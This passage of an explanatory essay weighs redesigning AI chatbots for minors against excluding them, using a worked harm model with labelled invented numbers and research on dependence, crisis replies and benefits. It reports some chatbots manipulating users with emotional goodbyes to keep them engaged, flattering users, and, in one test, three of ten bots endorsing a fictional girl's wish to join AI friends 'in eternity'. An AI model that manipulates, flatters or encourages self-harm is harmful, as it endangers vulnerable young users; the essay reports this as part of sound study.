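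Two milder bills would leave minors some access. The CHAT Act, as introduced in 2025, would require a parent's consent before a minor could use a companion chatbot. The SAFE BOTS Act would require chatbots to tell minors they are talking to an AI, give them information about crisis services and suggest breaks. These requirements resemble those of SB 243 and would give companies little reason to exclude minors.

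According to LaCasse, states were still acting in place of Congress when Hochul signed New York's law, and 12 had passed some kind of chatbot safety law by July. President Trump had warned states not to regulate AI. Supporters will have to reintroduce any of the federal bills that has not passed by the time the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Gluck expects other states to consider California's and New York's laws as models when their legislatures return next year.

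## Whether minors are safer with a changed chatbot or with none

California's and New York's laws let a company either change its chatbot for minors or bar them from using it. The option that costs the company less may not be the safer one for minors.

Net harm here means the harm a chatbot does to the average minor minus the good it does. Zero is the position of a minor who has never used one, and a negative figure means the chatbot does more good than harm. After exclusion, a share s of minors moves to substitutes, a share c stays in the adult version under a false age, and the rest stop. If net harm is M on the substitutes, A in the adult version and W for those who go without, the average after exclusion is

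sM + cA + (1 − s − c)W

The numbers below are invented. The redesigned chatbot has a net harm of 4 per minor, the substitutes 15 and the adult version 12.

| Situation | s | c | W | Exclusion | Redesign | Safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of minors move or stay | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 6.9 | 4 | Redesign |
| Most minors stop | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.7 | 4 | Exclusion |
| Most stop, but lose help they relied on | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2 | 4.3 | 4 | Redesign |

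In the first row, the minors who move add 4.5 to the average and those who lie about their age add 2.4. In the third row, W is 2 because a teenager who had come to depend on the chatbot for help is worse off without it than if she had never used it. W does not include the loss of the chatbot's benefits, because the redesigned chatbot's figure already accounts for them.

Even when there is a version for teenagers, some minors will use the adult one. If 10 percent do, the average under redesign rises from 4 to 4.8. If the redesigned chatbot does more good than harm, as a homework assistant might, exclusion is safer only if the excluded minors find something that does them even more good.

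Nobody has measured these quantities on a common scale for any real chatbot. Researchers have studied parts of the problem, and their results differ between companion and general-purpose chatbots.

### Loneliness and dependence

Young people who use chatbots as companions tend to be lonelier than those who don't, but it is unclear how much of the difference the chatbots cause. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33 percent had used AI as a companion, and that those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. The researchers warned that lonely people might be turning to AI, AI might be affecting their social lives, or something else might explain the link.

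Comparing chatbot users with non-users without accounting for home life could easily lead researchers to blame the chatbot for the effects of an unhappy home. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026) reports that young people with comfortable family finances, a safe home and a good relationship with a caregiver rated their lives 3.4 points higher out of 10 than those without all three. However, the survey used non-random online samples in 14 of the countries it covered, many of the participants were adults, and Pinterest's charitable fund supported it.

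*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a study that surveyed the same 3,843 adolescents twice, which can show whether distress or dependence on chatbots came first. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. The distressed adolescents seemed to be using chatbots to escape. This is some of the best evidence against the view that chatbots are a main cause of teenagers' distress, although two surveys can miss harm that develops more slowly or affects only a few people.

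*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points more towards harm. It surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used the chatbots more intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and sustained use was associated with lower well-being. The effect was small. A user one standard deviation above average in initial intensity had well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower through sustained use, equivalent to less than half a point on an IQ test.

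Zhang and colleagues found that spending less time with people in person accounted for most of the link between chatbot use and lower well-being. But they measured all three in the same follow-up survey, so unhappy users may have withdrawn from friends first and then turned to the chatbot. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not answer the follow-up survey, and the researchers did not set out to study minors.

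A small average effect can hide serious harm to a few teenagers. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) analysed 318 posts about Character.AI by users who gave their ages as 13 to 17. Many had started using it for emotional support or creative play. Some then lost sleep, fell behind at school or grew apart from people they knew, and some relapsed after trying to quit. Troubled users are more likely to post about their chatbot use, so the posts show that these harms can occur but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

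Experiments could separate cause from correlation, but few last long. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which researchers assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion or to play word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks after the trial, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. This counts against the idea that companions are addictive for everyone, but it is less informative about a lonely 14-year-old who seeks one out, because the researchers chose who would use the companion.

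The purpose of the conversation also seems to matter. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur et al., 2026), a review, describes a study of young adults in which those who used AI for emotional support had more depression and anxiety, while those who used it for learning had less depression, anxiety and loneliness. These are correlations too, and happier students may study more. But they give no reason to think that using a chatbot for learning is as risky as using it for emotional support.

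### How chatbots respond to a teenager in crisis

Chatbots' replies are easier to test than their long-term effects. *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 companion and 10 general-purpose chatbots. A researcher posed as three adolescents, one with suicidal thoughts, one who had been sexually assaulted, and one with a drug or alcohol problem. Two paediatricians rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

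| Share of conversations | Companion | General-purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Clinically appropriate | 22% | 83% |
| Highest rating for empathy | 42% | 93% |
| Recognised the need for further care | 40% | 90% |
| Referred the user to a specific resource | 11% | 73% |

General-purpose chatbots did better than companion apps even on empathy, although warmth is the companion apps' main selling point. The test covered only three conversations with each chatbot, and the data date from the first half of 2025. Companies have since changed their models and added protections for teenagers, so the current gap could be larger or smaller.

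Given these results, it matters which chatbot teenagers switch to when they lose access to another. A teenager who loses a companion chatbot and starts confiding in a general-purpose one may get better help in an emergency, while one who loses ChatGPT and turns to a companion app may get worse help.

General-purpose chatbots still have serious weaknesses. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a research review by Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), found that chatbots had become better at responding to direct statements about suicide but often missed hints spread over several messages, which is how adolescents tend to reveal such thoughts. The review also describes a test from Clark (2025), *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*. A fictional girl told ten therapy and companion chatbots that she wanted to join her AI friends "in eternity", and three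 of the ten supported the idea.

All of this research used invented conversations. Zuromski and colleagues found no study that had followed young chatbot users to see whether the conversations changed their risk of suicide or their chances of getting treatment. They also question how much a hotline number helps. None of the adults interviewed about using chatbots during a crisis had called a crisis line that the chatbot suggested. If teenagers behave similarly, the hotline referrals that testers counted in ChatGPT's teenage version may be weak evidence that anyone got help. Zuromski and colleagues work for Crisis Text Line, which offers human support by text message, so they have a professional interest in directing people to services like theirs.

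### How much a redesign can change

A redesign can reduce teenagers' attachment to a chatbot, though it may also make the chatbot less useful. For *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) recruited 284 American children aged 11 to 15, each with a parent. The children read two conversations in which a student complained that classmates had ignored their ideas for a group project. In one, the chatbot spoke like a friend, with lines such as "I've got your back no matter what happens." In the other, it gave similar advice but pointed out that AI has no feelings. The children rated both chatbots from 1 to 5.

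| Average rating | Friendly style | Plain style |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Resemblance to a human | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Likeability | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 |

Emotional closeness fell by about 0.6 of a standard deviation, a fairly large effect for a change of wording. New York's law requires much the same change, since it forbids a chatbot from implying that it has feelings or a relationship with a minor. Helpfulness fell by more than trust did, although Kim and colleagues describe the two styles as similarly helpful, so the plain style seems to lose some of the benefit along with the attachment.

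The children who preferred the friendly style had worse relationships with their families and peers, and more stress and anxiety, than the other children. They most need the protection of a redesign, but they may be the first to leave for another provider's warmer chatbot. Redesigning a chatbot can therefore also lead minors to switch, though probably fewer than barring them would. The experiment cannot show how many would switch, because the children only read the conversations. It also did not test whether the plain style prevents dependence over weeks of real use.

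### What minors gain from chatbots

Many young people already ask chatbots for help with their feelings. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick et al., 2025) reports an early 2025 survey of 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21, in which 13.1 percent said they had asked generative AI for advice or help when sad, angry or nervous. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor et al., 2026) reports that the figure was 19.2 percent when the same research group asked 1,009 people a similar question in November 2025. Slightly different wording may explain part of the rise.

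In the later survey, 92 percent of those who had asked for advice found it helpful, though only 25 percent found it very helpful. McBain and colleagues point out that users may like a chatbot's advice because it flatters them. About 63 percent had told nobody that they used a chatbot for advice, and only 16 percent had told a trusted adult. Secrecy may be part of the appeal for a teenager who is ashamed to ask for help, but it also means nobody notices if the advice is bad.

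The survey gives mixed support to the idea that chatbots help people who have no one else. About 70 percent of those who had sought a chatbot's advice had not spoken to a clinician about their mental health in the previous six months. However, young people who had spoken to one were more likely to use a chatbot for advice (28 percent, against 19 percent of everyone surveyed). Many evidently used chatbots alongside professional care, or because they were more distressed to begin with.

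European and British surveys give higher figures for broader questions. Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026) reports that nearly half of people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot. But 68 percent found it easy to discuss such things with friends, and 61 percent with parents. The British youth charity OnSide surveyed 5,035 people aged 11 to 18 and found that two in five turned to AI for advice, company or support. One-fifth of those users found it easier than talking to a real person, according to Gizmodo's *An Alarming Number of Teens Say They Turn To AI For Company*. So most young people can confide in friends or parents as well as a chatbot. Those who have only a chatbot would lose the most if providers excluded minors, but a bad chatbot might also harm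 them the most.

Trials show that some chatbots can relieve distress. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 randomised trials with 29,637 participants and combined the results of 26. Chatbots reduced distress by 0.35 standard deviations on average. If distress follows a bell curve, the typical chatbot user ended up less distressed than about 64 percent of the comparison group.

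That result does not directly apply to ChatGPT or Character.AI. The trials tested chatbots built to improve health, and the review covered people aged 15 to 39. Chatbots that chose from prepared replies had consistent benefits, but the evidence on those that generated their own replies was inconclusive. Still, the result suggests that a provider could offer teenagers a narrow, tested mental health tool even if it bars them from open-ended chat.

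Companion chatbots may also have benefits. In their later study of Reddit posts, Namvarpour and colleagues cite research in which companions temporarily relieved loneliness and let users rehearse difficult social situations. In a study of adult students described by Zuromski and colleagues, 3 percent of those who used an AI companion said it had prevented them from attempting suicide. Preventing suicide attempts would outweigh a great deal of lost sleep, but the students could not know what they would have done without the chatbot. Zuromski and colleagues found no comparable research on minors.

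Chatbots plausibly help young people learn, but their popularity does not prove it. In Gallup's survey, 82 percent of young people had used AI to look up information and 68 percent had asked it for advice. Pupils may learn more if they ask for explanations and less if they copy answers. Nagata and colleagues cite a survey in which 59 percent of American teenagers said students at their school regularly used AI to cheat. A homework version that guides pupils through a problem is meant to discourage copying while still letting them ask for explanations, which a ban cannot do.

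### The services minors might use instead

The danger of substitutes depends on which ones minors choose. Suppose, in the invented example, that half of those who move go to a general-purpose chatbot with a net harm of 1 and half to a companion app with a net harm of 15, for an average of 8. In the first row of the table, the net harm of exclusion then falls from 6.9 to 4.8, which is still above the 4 for redesign. If better age checks also halve the share who stay under a false age, and the minors those checks remove stop using chatbots, the net harm of exclusion falls to 3.6, making it safer than redesign.

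Journalists found that small developers recruited teenagers after Character.AI's ban, but nobody knows how many teenagers switched to them. The crisis tests by Brewster and colleagues are the best available evidence of what those teenagers might encounter. All ten general-purpose chatbots had a policy on self-harm, compared with seven of the 15 companion chatbots. Nine of the companions set a minimum age of 18, but only five of the 15 had a standard process for checking age, and asking users to type in a birth date counted as one.

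These tests may understate the danger of little-known apps. Brewster and colleagues chose the most visited chatbots and left out pornographic ones. The typical companion app in their sample had about 1.8 million visits a month, compared with 152 million for the typical general-purpose chatbot. Even the companion apps were therefore far more popular than an app with a few hundred users. Brewster and colleagues did not compare large companion apps with small ones, so their results cannot show whether a teenager leaving Character.AI would usually find something worse.

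A teenager with a good computer can download an open-weight model and run it herself, with no provider to check her age, alert her parents or improve the safeguards later. A small developer can also build a companion app on such a model and remove its restrictions. No published test seems to compare these models with the large providers' chatbots in conversations with teenagers in crisis. M is therefore a guess for open-weight models, though the fact that no one is responsible for safety is a reason to guess high.

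The minors who move are also unlikely to be typical. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people who used Character.AI most intensively at the start were the most likely to be using it a year later. If heavy users are also the most determined to find a replacement, a small s can still account for much of the harm. In the second row of the table, 10 percent move. If they are the heaviest users and their net harm on substitutes is 40 instead of 15, the result for exclusion rises from 2.7 to 5.2, and exclusion is no longer safer.

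### Younger children and older teenagers

Younger children probably gain less from companion chatbots and are easier to mislead. The Express Tribune reports on a survey of American teenagers in which 13- and 14-year-olds were more likely than 15- to 17-year-olds to trust a companion chatbot's advice. Kim and colleagues cite research in which children under 15 sometimes described chatbots as friends similar to their human friends.

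Older teenagers are more likely to want the help. In the November 2025 survey, about 10 percent of those aged 12 to 14 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, compared with 19 percent of those aged 15 to 17 and 25 percent of those aged 18 to 21. These are shares of respondents, not weighted to match the US population. Older teenagers may also have more unsupervised time online and be better at getting around a block, which would raise both s and c.

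Excluding a 12-year-old from companion chatbots therefore looks more promising than excluding a 17-year-old. A parent can also supervise the younger child more easily, so a general-purpose chatbot on a linked account may be a reasonable alternative to a ban. Much of this is inference, because few of these studies included children under 11 and none compared excluded children with children who kept a redesigned chatbot.

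A single rule for everyone under 18 ignores these differences. California's law accounts for some of them by giving parents of under-16s more control. A company could go further by offering a restricted companion to 16- and 17-year-olds and none to younger children, but its age checks would then have to tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old, which face scans do poorly.

### The precautionary case for exclusion

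Supporters of exclusion argue that a company should show that its chatbot is safe for minors before offering it to them, much as a drug company must test a medicine before selling it. Common Sense Media's testing institute asked OpenAI for this kind of proof in 2026. No company can yet cite a study that follows its young users over several years. Supporters also argue that waiting does limited harm, because a teenager who cannot use a companion chatbot now can try one as an adult, while a suicide is irreversible.

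Adolescents are particularly vulnerable. Zuromski and colleagues note that they are more sensitive than adults to rewards and social approval, and companion apps aim to keep users engaged by forming an emotional bond. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that the manipulative goodbyes De Freitas studied did increase engagement. One of the six apps did not use them, but a company that makes money from users' attention has little reason to avoid them.

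People who favour precaution may also object to judging a chatbot by its average effect. A chatbot that slightly improves the lives of 999,999 teenagers and contributes to the death of one could do more good than harm on average. Someone can still think it wrong to offer that chatbot, because the teenager who died got none of the benefit that supposedly made up for her death. We accept such trades elsewhere, for example when we let teenagers drive, but we usually require training and a test first.

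The strongest reply is that excluding minors is also an untested intervention. A regulator can largely keep an unapproved medicine out of pharmacies, but a chatbot company that bars minors can't keep them off other chatbots, and may send some of them to worse ones. Anyone who demands proof that a redesigned chatbot is safe should also ask for proof that minors are safer after a ban, and no such proof exists. The study of 3,843 adolescents strengthens this reply, because if distress usually comes before dependence, a ban removes one way of coping without relieving the distress.

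A company could get better evidence by releasing a teenage version to some consenting families, chosen at random, several months before others, and comparing sleep, schoolwork, friendships and use of other chatbots in the two groups. This would measure the effects of having access and of going without at the same time. Such a trial would be hard to justify for a companion chatbot that had already failed basic crisis tests, and one with a few thousand families would be too small to detect an effect on suicide.

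### The case for access

Opponents of exclusion point first to minors who have few alternatives. About 40 percent of American adolescents who had a major depressive episode in the past year received no mental health care, according to figures cited by McBain and colleagues. A family that can't afford a therapist or a tutor may have only a free chatbot. Governor Newsom's argument against California's vetoed bill also applies, since pupils who never use AI at school age may be less prepared for jobs that require it.

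The evidence on inequality is suggestive but limited. Spark & Stitch Institute's *Getting Closer* describes a study that grouped young people by how they used AI. The largest group used it often but within limits, and had the strongest social lives. A much smaller group gave AI human roles and had the riskiest habits. Those who did not use AI were the loneliest and most isolated, but they were also the poorest, so poverty may explain both their isolation and their lack of access. In the November 2025 survey, the odds of seeking a chatbot's advice at least monthly were about five times as high for Black users as for white users. That estimate is based on only 16 Black users, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 21.

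Children's rights provide an argument that does not depend on average outcomes. Under the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, children have the right to seek and receive information, and governments should respect their developing ability to make their own decisions. On this view, a 17-year-old who wants to ask a chatbot about contraception or her sexuality has her own claim to that information, even if her parents or a cautious company would prefer that she not ask. The United States has signed the Convention but never ratified it, so American teenagers cannot enforce it in court.

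The same Convention requires governments to protect children from exploitation and to treat their best interests as a primary consideration, so it supports redesign more clearly than it supports unrestricted access. A right to information does not amount to a right to a companion chatbot. A government could bar minors from companions and still protect their access to information by ensuring they can use a general-purpose chatbot.

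The argument from equality has a similar weakness. If rich teenagers see therapists while poor ones confide in a chatbot that misses signs of suicide risk, access to the chatbot has not made them equal. Zuromski and colleagues warn that a comforting chatbot may lead a young person to delay seeking professional help while their symptoms get worse. A government can also use cheap chatbots as an excuse not to pay for school counsellors. But banning chatbots does not provide counsellors either, and teenagers on a waiting list still have to find someone to talk to while they wait.
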